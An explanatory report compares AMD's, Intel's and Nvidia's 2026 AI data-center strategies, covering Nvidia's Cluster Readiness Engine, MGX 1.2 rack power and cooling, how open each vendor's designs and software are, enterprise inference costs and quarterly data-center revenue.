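When many GPUs train one model, they exchange results after each step, and all of them wait for the slowest. If one of 1,000 GPUs takes 25 percent longer per step, the job runs at 80 percent of its normal speed, which loses as much work as switching off 200 GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) warns that a server with such a GPU may pass basic health checks and appear as busy as usual, so the operator may notice the problem only after the job has started.

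The Cluster Readiness Engine looks for these servers before customers use them. It works with two other Apache-licensed DSX programs, AI Cluster Runtime and NVSentinel. Suppose an operator adds 64 servers to a running data center:

1. AI Cluster Runtime produces a configuration with exact versions of the drivers and other software. The operator's usual deployment tool installs it on every server, so differences in software are less likely to distort the tests.
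2. A controller keeps customers' jobs off the new servers until they pass.
3. The Cluster Readiness Engine has the GPUs exchange large amounts of data, for example by adding up numbers from all of them and returning the total to each one. It can also train a language model for a short time. Meanwhile, it measures speed and watches for hardware errors.
4. If a group of servers fails, the engine splits it and tests the parts separately. With one faulty server among 64, it can test groups of 32, then 16, 8, 4 and 2, and find the server in six rounds of halving. Two or more faults would take longer because both halves of a group could fail.
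5. The engine records the server's name and a reason, which can be a hardware failure, a result below the required speed or a job that did not finish.
6. If the operator has enabled automatic repairs, NVSentinel keeps new jobs off the server, moves existing ones elsewhere and tries to fix the fault. It can then start another test before the server returns to work.

The same tests are useful long after the servers arrive, because a driver update can slow down a cluster that passed its first test. AI Cluster Runtime can trigger a new test when it detects such a change.

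#### An outside trial

The first version of the engine came out on 1 September, six weeks before Nvidia presented it at the summit. On 2 September, vCluster's *A first look at NVIDIA Cluster Readiness Engine* (2026) described a trial on two rented servers, each with one A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020. vCluster sells software for dividing data centers among customers, which the article also promotes.

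The two GPUs exchanged data at 0.55 gigabytes per second, and the engine reported a pass after almost six minutes. That speed is very low for AI servers, since an 800-gigabit connection can carry 100 gigabytes per second. The servers had only an ordinary network connection, and vCluster had deliberately set the required speed at 0.5 gigabytes per second, just below what it had measured beforehand.

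The first version had no default minimum speeds, so unless the operator set one, even a very slow cluster could pass if the test finished. The trial also exposed smaller problems. The engine did not detect that the servers were in Google's cloud, one documented setting did not work, and the report omitted the largest data transfers because the program read only part of the log.

This trial is good evidence that outsiders can install and run the program, but it does not test how well the engine finds faulty servers, because neither server was faulty. Nvidia has since tested more hardware, including GB200 and GB300 systems, according to its *Validation Results*. The software has also reached at least version 0.10, which works with older versions of Kubernetes than earlier releases did. Because the software changes so quickly, an operator should try each new version on spare servers first.

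Nvidia also lists its GPU Operator, which installs drivers and related tools, as a requirement for the engine. Anyone running AMD or Intel GPUs would need different tests and tools.

### The Vera Rubin designs

Nvidia contributed the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to OCP through MGX, its modular architecture for servers and racks, according to *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (Gibson, 2026). MGX gives manufacturers common dimensions and connections so that they can combine different processors, network cards and storage without designing each system from scratch.

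Nvidia made a similar contribution for its previous generation in 2024. It covered the rack, the mechanical design of the trays, and cooling and temperature specifications, according to COTS Journal's *NVIDIA Contributes Blackwell Platform Design to Open Hardware Ecosystem*. It also covered the space that the NVLink cable cartridges occupy. A manufacturer could use that to leave room for the cartridges, but not to make its own chips communicate over NVLink. The Vera Rubin contribution probably has a similar limit.

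At the summit, Nvidia also presented a design specification for its rack of 256 Vera CPUs, although 凤凰网's list of announcements omits it. The CPU rack and the Vera Rubin rack both belong to the third generation of MGX. According to Nvidia, racks of this generation have the same limits on power, cooling and size. An operator can therefore prepare part of a building before deciding which of the racks to install there.

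### What MGX 1.2 changes

The updated specification, MGX 1.2, allows racks of up to 250 kilowatts. Nvidia puts so much power in one rack partly because Vera Rubin connects its 72 GPUs with copper, which can carry very fast signals only a few metres. Spreading the GPUs across several racks would make each rack easier to cool but would lengthen the connections. Most of the other changes in MGX 1.2 deal with the heat and electric current that come with this much power in one rack.

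#### Cooling connectors

Removing 250 kilowatts with air alone would take about 14 cubic metres of air per second, under the assumptions used earlier for Helion. Water that warms by 10 degrees could remove the same heat at about 6 litres per second. MGX 1.2 therefore includes liquid-cooled compute trays without fans.

Liquid cooling makes repairs harder if a technician has to detach hoses from each tray. MGX 1.2 uses blind-mate connectors, which line up and join as the tray slides into the rack, so nobody has to reach behind the rack. They must also seal when someone removes a tray, or coolant could leak onto the electronics. The connectors need standard dimensions so that a tray from one manufacturer fits the coolant supply in another manufacturer's rack.

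In the Vera Rubin tray, a central manifold distributes the coolant and a circuit board replaces many cables, according to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* (2025). NVIDIA says that eliminating cables, hoses and fans also shortens assembly, which used to take hours. Workers have fewer connections to get wrong, but a fault in a shared board or manifold may force an operator to remove the whole tray.

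#### The 5,000-ampere busbar

The busbar can carry 5,000 amperes, twice what a 120-kilowatt rack needs at 48 volts. Doubling the current without producing more heat would require a bar with four times the cross-section. Nvidia instead cools the bar with liquid, which lets it carry more current without making the rack larger, HardverFokusz.hu reports.

This solution has little room for growth. Racks usually run at 48 to 54 volts, according to 张 in *英伟达开放Vera Rubin机架设计，AI数据中心标准之争提前打响*. At those voltages, 5,000 amperes deliver 240 to 270 kilowatts, so the bar is only just large enough. A future one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts, so Nvidia and several partners are working on 800-volt systems.

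#### 19-inch equipment

Many ordinary servers, switches and storage systems are 19 inches wide. Native support for this width mainly improves compatibility, because an operator can mount conventional equipment in an MGX rack without adapters and keep using products it already owns. High-power racks still need ordinary switches and management equipment, although the increase in power does not itself require 19-inch support.

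MGX 1.2 also standardizes the power and cooling connections and lets manufacturers choose what goes into the bays for network cards and other input and output devices. They could use the bays for more network connections or for storage without redesigning the rest of the tray.

### Projects with Meta, Cisco, Google and Visionbay

Nvidia announced several other projects with partners at the summit. Mitchell describes these four:

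- **Meta** will use Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch chips in its own N-IceCube switch, which runs Meta's open-source network software. Nvidia's technology for splitting traffic across up to eight independent networks is meant to connect more than 100,000 GPUs with fewer layers of switches.
- **Cisco** and Nvidia introduced USFP, a format for the plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light. Each module has 16 lanes of 400 gigabits per second, or 6.4 terabits per second in each direction, and 杨 (2026), in *英伟达开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计*, puts the gain in energy efficiency at about 1.3 times.
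- **Google** and Nvidia plan to support Falcon, Google's method for moving data reliably over Ethernet, in future Nvidia network cards. The two companies' cards could then communicate using the same method.
- **Visionbay** announced K-1, a planned AI data center design that distributes power at 800 volts, with electrical and cooling equipment from Vertiv. Operators could introduce the higher voltage in stages instead of rebuilding everything at once.

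Nvidia also joined AMD, Google and Meta in publishing version 0.7 of the Open Data Center Specification. It covers the building around the racks, including power supply, cooling and layout. A common specification lets an owner plan a building before choosing a chip supplier. AMD's participation makes it less likely that the specification suits only Nvidia's products.

### What stayed closed

A manufacturer can't build a working Vera Rubin rack from the contributed designs alone. It still has to buy the Rubin GPUs, the Vera CPUs and the chips that switch NVLink traffic. Nvidia did not release the designs of any of these chips.

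NVLink also remains under Nvidia's control. Nvidia describes NVLink Fusion as a program that lets other companies connect their own CPUs and AI chips to Nvidia's infrastructure. The program gives selected products access to NVLink but does not make it a public standard that anyone may implement. MGX 1.2 mentions an "interoperable" interconnect infrastructure for the rack, which probably means that physical parts from different suppliers fit together.

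The summit announcements also left CUDA closed. Developers can download it for free, but Nvidia's licence governs its use. Nvidia has opened some of the code around CUDA, including parts of its Linux driver.

Installing an open program can also install closed software. The Cluster Readiness Engine requires GPU Operator, whose source code is Apache-licensed. But Nvidia notes that GPU Operator includes components under Nvidia's end-user licences, and that anyone who installs it accepts those terms. A data center operator who wants only open software would have to check the licences of everything the program installs, not just its source code.

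### Who gains from the open designs?

Industry analysts, whom 张 does not name, think Nvidia's commercial strategy is to open its specifications early so that data centers develop around its products, just as demand spreads from GPUs to CPUs and networking. The market is large enough to make this worthwhile. The research firm IDC expects spending on equipment that meets OCP standards to reach about $800 billion in 2029. A year earlier, it forecast $295 billion for 2029.

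Free designs can increase Nvidia's chip sales. Suppose a data center costs $100 million, of which $60 million goes to Nvidia for chips and $40 million to other suppliers for everything else. If common designs make the other equipment 10 percent cheaper, the same data center costs $96 million. A customer with a fixed budget can then build about 4 percent more capacity and buy about 4 percent more chips, without Nvidia cutting its prices.

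Nvidia's influence also extends to companies that don't make computers. Shortly before the summit, it set technical requirements for batteries and liquid cooling systems under a program called DSX Ready (Vincent, 2026, *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint*). Hitachi Energy, Tesla, LG, Vertiv and LiquidStack are among the suppliers involved. If suppliers design their products for Nvidia's racks first, an Nvidia competitor may have to follow the same requirements or pay to have the products changed.

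A common tray leaves server makers fewer engineering decisions, so they may also have less room to distinguish their products. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) argue that Nvidia now designs the whole rack as a single unit of computing. Server makers can still compete on price, delivery and service.

The criticism applies more to the DSX software than to the hardware designs. A customer that switched to another company's chips could keep the building and much of its power and cooling equipment, and might keep the racks if the new supplier made trays to fit them. Most of the DSX software would need replacing or extensive changes, so a customer that builds its daily operations around it has one more reason to stay with Nvidia.

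Nvidia says customers need data centers sooner. According to 张, Joe DeLaere, who works on AI infrastructure at the company, said the real bottleneck is how fast the industry can build and deploy AI factories. With a common design, several manufacturers can make the same connectors, busbars and trays, so a builder can turn to another supplier when one runs out. Nvidia says more than 200 partners already use MGX designs.

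Delays are expensive enough to support this argument. Nvidia's price for a Vera Rubin rack is not public, but the $5 million reported for AMD's Helios is a rough guide. If the owner writes off a $5 million rack over five years, each month of waiting for parts costs about $83,000. For a site with 1,000 racks, that is $83 million a month, before counting lost revenue.

The time the designs save is less certain. According to 杨, Nvidia claims that the DSX programs help cloud providers turn installed hardware into a working cluster within hours. That covers only the last stage, after the building has power and cooling and the racks have arrived. Nvidia does not appear to have published construction times for comparable sites with and without the common designs. Such a comparison would also have to account for other causes of delay, such as waiting for chips or a grid connection.

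## How did the three companies' strategies differ?

AMD and Intel promoted hardware that customers can adapt to their own work and buildings, while Nvidia promoted a common design for whole AI data centers. All three call their approach open. Nvidia has contributed more of its own designs to OCP than the other two, but its racks depend on more proprietary technology. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for its latest quarter, nearly seven times as much as AMD and Intel combined.

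### What the executives said

Lisa Su said at the summit that no single company has all the best parts, and that AMD wants to make it easy to combine different kinds of processors in one data center. Dan McNamara applied the same argument to Helion. Gibson reports that McNamara listed personal agents, business applications, code execution and complex workflows as jobs with different hardware needs, and said partners could build Helion systems around them.

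Both of AMD's example configurations contain only AMD processors, so the mixture Su described would mostly come from connecting Helion to other companies' machines. Customers can also design mixed systems themselves. For example, OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC Turin as the host CPU for its first custom AI chips, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). AMD may eventually supply more of the mixture itself, because it has agreed to buy Taalas, which develops specialized inference chips.

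Nicolas Dubé, a corporate vice president at Intel, summed up the company's approach as "put every prompt in its place". An agent might send a simple question to a small model on an Intel D-series card and a harder one to a large model on more powerful hardware, then run the resulting code on a Xeon CPU. AMD's token router is similar, at least in choosing between models.

Anil Nanduri, who is responsible for AI products in Intel's data center group, told customers that inference was becoming "the defining AI workload". AMD also expects most AI computing capacity to go to inference. Su put the share at roughly 60 percent in July, according to Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs*. Nanduri wants the D-series to make inference practical in companies' existing data centers, without special racks or cooling. Intel's CPU racks, however, probably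 need liquid cooling.

Nvidia vice president Ian Buck announced that the company would open its Vera Rubin rack and tray designs. According to 张, Nvidia expects this to make development easier for server makers and data centers quicker and cheaper to build. Gibson reports that Nvidia's stated aim is a "common foundation" for AI infrastructure. The company has also introduced DSX POD, a reference design for a complete Vera Rubin data center in modular containers that partners assemble and test before delivery.

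AMD and Intel offer to fit the hardware to the customer, while Nvidia asks customers to build to its design. Nvidia's approach saves the most engineering work at a new site, where nothing prevents a standard layout. AMD's and Intel's approaches make more sense for a company that already has a building or does not yet know what its agents will do.

Each strategy also suits what the company sells. Nvidia makes the GPUs, CPUs and network equipment for an entire rack. Intel has no GPU system to match Vera Rubin, so it benefits if customers decide that many requests don't need one. AMD sells both large GPU racks and CPUs, so it can profit however customers divide the work between them.

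Nvidia's strategy seems unlikely to change soon, although its founder, Jensen Huang, has stepped down as chief executive. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and interim chief executive, said in November that the product roadmap was on track, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

### Intended buyers

The companies want to sell to three main groups: hyperscale operators, specialist AI clouds (often called neoclouds) that rent out GPUs, and enterprises that run agents on their own premises.

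AMD designed the CPU-only Helion for hyperscale operators and the all-in-one version for enterprises. On 3 November, Su described a CPU-only rack with up to 144 Venice chips and nearly 74,000 threads. At 256 cores per chip, the rack would have up to 36,864 cores, 12.5 percent more than the maximum AMD had announced in October. She said every major server manufacturer planned to offer Helion and the first systems would ship before the end of the year.

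The first customers for Helios, AMD's GPU rack, were all large companies: Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. When an analyst asked about the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027, Su said AMD knew which data centers the GPUs would go to. At 246 kilowatts per rack, before allowing for cooling and other equipment, 3 gigawatts would power about 12,000 Helios racks, more than almost any enterprise will ever buy.

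Intel reports strong demand from all three groups. It aims the D-series mainly at enterprises, but is also working with neoclouds and lists AI services shared by many customers among the card's uses. Some resellers doubt that enterprises get much of Intel's attention. Alexey Stolyar, technology chief of the systems integrator International Computer Concepts, says in Martin's *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short* (2026) that Intel is chasing "big deals" while resellers get "less and less attention". He sees the same pattern at AMD and Nvidia.

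Nvidia built its summit software for cloud providers whose customers share a data center. Hyperscale operators accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's latest quarterly data center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises together accounted for $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Hyperscale revenue grew more slowly, by about 70 percent based on these figures, so Nvidia's customer base is spreading beyond the largest operators. But Nvidia combines AI clouds with companies that run their own hardware, so the figures don't show how much each group bought.

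### Are enterprises moving inference in-house?

Bob Venero, who runs the reseller Future Tech Enterprise, told Martin that customers "blew through their token budgets" because they had let agents run unregulated. He said they were now looking to run agents and models on their own premises, both to control costs and for security. Venero sees this as a large opportunity for resellers, although hyperscale operators and neoclouds are currently building much of the new capacity.

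Agents can run up such bills because they resend the whole conversation at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, and its conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per step. If a cloud model handles every step, it reads 2.55 million tokens in total. At the earlier illustrative price of $5 per million, one task costs almost $13, without counting the model's output. A company with 200 employees who each start 10 such tasks a day would spend about $25,500 a day.

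The company could also reduce that bill without buying hardware. Many cloud services charge less for text they have recently processed. If the discount on repeated text were 90 percent, the same tasks would cost about $3,450 a day. The company could also limit the number of steps or send easy tasks to a cheaper model. Agents without limits would waste capacity on a company's own GPUs too, so Venero's customers need spending controls wherever their models run.

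Venero's account is plausible, but he sells the equipment these customers would need. Stolyar, who also sells computing systems, expects AI work to return to companies' own premises "at some point", which suggests that even he does not think it has happened yet.

The chip makers' financial results provide only indirect evidence. AMD's server sales to enterprises more than doubled in the third quarter, and it gained dozens of first-time customers in financial services, communications, retail and health care. Those companies may have bought the servers for databases and other ordinary software, and higher prices probably account for some of the growth. Nvidia does not report inference and training revenue separately, as Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

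In Vincent's *DCF Poll* (2026), the trade publication Data Center Frontier asked its readers on 4 December whether they would prefer to buy racks such as AMD's Helios, which HPE is now shipping, rent capacity from Google Cloud or Amazon's AWS, or do some of both. The answers will show readers' preferences, which may differ from what their employers buy. A better test would be to ask companies what share of their tokens they process on their own hardware, and to ask again a year later.

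### How open is each company's approach?

A company can call a product open because it has published the design, because customers can replace some of the parts with a competitor's, or because the software's source code is available. The table therefore compares the companies on four separate questions.

| | AMD | Intel | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it contributed the rack design to OCP? | Planned for Helion | No announcement for the Xeon racks, though many follow the published Open Rack v3 standard | Yes, for the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray |
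| On what terms can others use the design? | Not stated | OCP's licence covers Open Rack v3, but not necessarily the servers inside | OCP's licences allow free use and changes once it publishes a design |
| Can customers use rivals' chips? | Yes, by connecting other companies' GPU racks | Yes, because the D-series fits standard slots | Only chips from approved partners can use NVLink |
| Which software ties customers to the vendor? | Code tuned for AMD's GPUs | Code tuned for Intel's GPUs | CUDA and most of DSX |

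#### Published designs

Nvidia has contributed its Vera Rubin rack designs, while AMD has only said that it will contribute its own. 电子产品世界's *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the contribution through the Open DC Initiative. The announcement doesn't establish that OCP has approved the contribution.

If the first Helion racks ship this year and OCP publishes the specification in 2027, customers will have bought a rack described as open before outsiders can copy it.

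#### Rivals' chips

Agents running on Helion can use models running on Nvidia GPUs over the network. The D-series uses a standard PCIe slot, so a server maker could combine it with an AMD CPU if Intel's software supports the combination and the server maker tests it.

Nvidia's fast connections are more restrictive, but selected partners can use them through NVLink Fusion. Nvidia has extended its work with the chip designer MediaTek so that custom AI chips can use its racks, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. This gives customers more choice of processor, but they still have to buy the surrounding technology from Nvidia.

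#### Software

AMD's ROCm software for GPUs is open and supports PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, according to IT-Online. A customer who works only through these programs can change GPU suppliers fairly easily. A customer who has written code specifically for AMD's chips will have to adapt it, even though ROCm's source code is public. Intel promises that applications will be portable across its own GPUs, which helps customers move to newer Intel GPUs but doesn't help them switch to another supplier.

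AI may weaken these ties. AMD's new ROCm.ai platform helps coding agents such as Claude and Codex write programs for its GPUs. If agents can also convert CUDA code reliably, Nvidia will lose some of the protection its software provides, though the same ability would also make it easier for customers to leave AMD.

Nvidia is moving into software its competitors rely on. It has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open AI models, and says the purchase will make AI more open and accessible. AMD advertises that its newest GPUs run Hugging Face's tools. After the acquisition, AMD's and Intel's customers would get many of their models and tools from a company Nvidia owns. They could keep using existing software under its open licences, but Nvidia would decide which hardware Hugging Face's own developers support first.

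Nvidia's designs mainly help manufacturers of compatible equipment. A company that may want to change chip suppliers later is better off with standard servers and cards, and with applications that avoid vendor-specific code.

### Data center revenue

The next table shows each company's latest results. The outlooks cover all of a company's products, not just those for data centers.

| | Data center revenue | Change from a year earlier | Date reported | Total revenue forecast for the next quarter |
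|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion | +110% | 17 November 2026 | $130 billion, plus or minus 3% |
| AMD | $8.5 billion | +97% | 3 November 2026 | $17 billion, plus or minus 3% |
| Intel | $7.3 billion | +78% | 29 October 2026 | $15–16 billion |

The figures come from Nvidia, 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) and Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). They cover slightly different periods because Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October, about a month after Intel's.

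Nvidia's data center revenue rose by about $19 billion from the previous quarter, an increase larger than what AMD and Intel together earned from data centers.

Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the coming quarter, 12 percent more than in the latest quarter, but the coming quarter has an extra week. Per week, revenue would rise by only about 4 percent. The forecast assumes that Nvidia will sell no data center processors in China.

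AMD expects its data center growth to accelerate as it produces more Helios racks and Venice CPUs. If revenue from its other businesses stayed flat, its forecast would imply data center revenue of about $12.2 billion, 42 percent more than in the third quarter. Intel expects total revenue to fall slightly from $16.5 billion. The memory shortage is hurting PC sales, and Intel's immediate priority is to make more Xeon CPUs. Its shares fell about 16 percent after it published the forecast, despite its fastest data center growth in 15 years.

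AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027 and its server CPU revenue to double, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026). Nvidia forecasts growth of about 75 percent for its fiscal 2028, which covers most of the same year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If AMD grew by 80 percent and Nvidia by 75 percent, the ratio of AMD's revenue to Nvidia's would rise by only about 3 percent.

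### Rivals or complements?

Venero told Martin that resellers need all three companies to keep pushing the limits. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* gives a technical reason to see their products as complements. Agents need CPUs as well as GPUs, so a customer who buys more Nvidia GPUs may also need more AMD or Intel CPUs.

The same article describes AMD as defending its EPYC business while Nvidia promotes its own Vera CPU. Constellation Research likewise thinks AMD is trying to become a counterweight to Nvidia's integrated systems. Each view is right about different products. A CPU-only Helion complements a Vera Rubin rack but competes with Nvidia's Vera CPU rack. Helios competes with Vera Rubin, and Intel's D-series competes with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000.

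The largest customers buy from more than one supplier. All five of the first Helios customers also use Nvidia's recent hardware or plan to. Microsoft and Oracle run Vera Rubin racks in their clouds, Meta and OpenAI are building with Vera CPUs, and Anthropic has expanded its access to Nvidia systems through cloud providers, according to TechPowerUp. Buying from both companies gives these customers more equipment during a shortage and a stronger position in price negotiations.

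Some of them also design their own chips, which compete with all three companies' GPUs. Each company has found a way to earn money from these chips. AMD sells host CPUs for OpenAI's chips, Intel more than doubled its custom chip revenue in a year, and Nvidia offers NVLink Fusion.

The shortage currently softens competition among the three companies. When each can sell nearly all the server chips it makes, an order for one does not necessarily take a sale from another. That could change as production expands. Nvidia has raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, and AMD and Intel are also trying to obtain or produce more.

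If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will have the most room to cut prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent in the latest quarter, compared with 54 percent for AMD and 43 percent for Intel. On average, a product that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $25 to make, AMD $46 and Intel $57. If all three halved their prices, Nvidia would still earn about twice its production costs, AMD would barely cover its own, and Intel would lose money on each sale. These are company-wide averages that include PC products, so margins on individual data center products may differ considerably.
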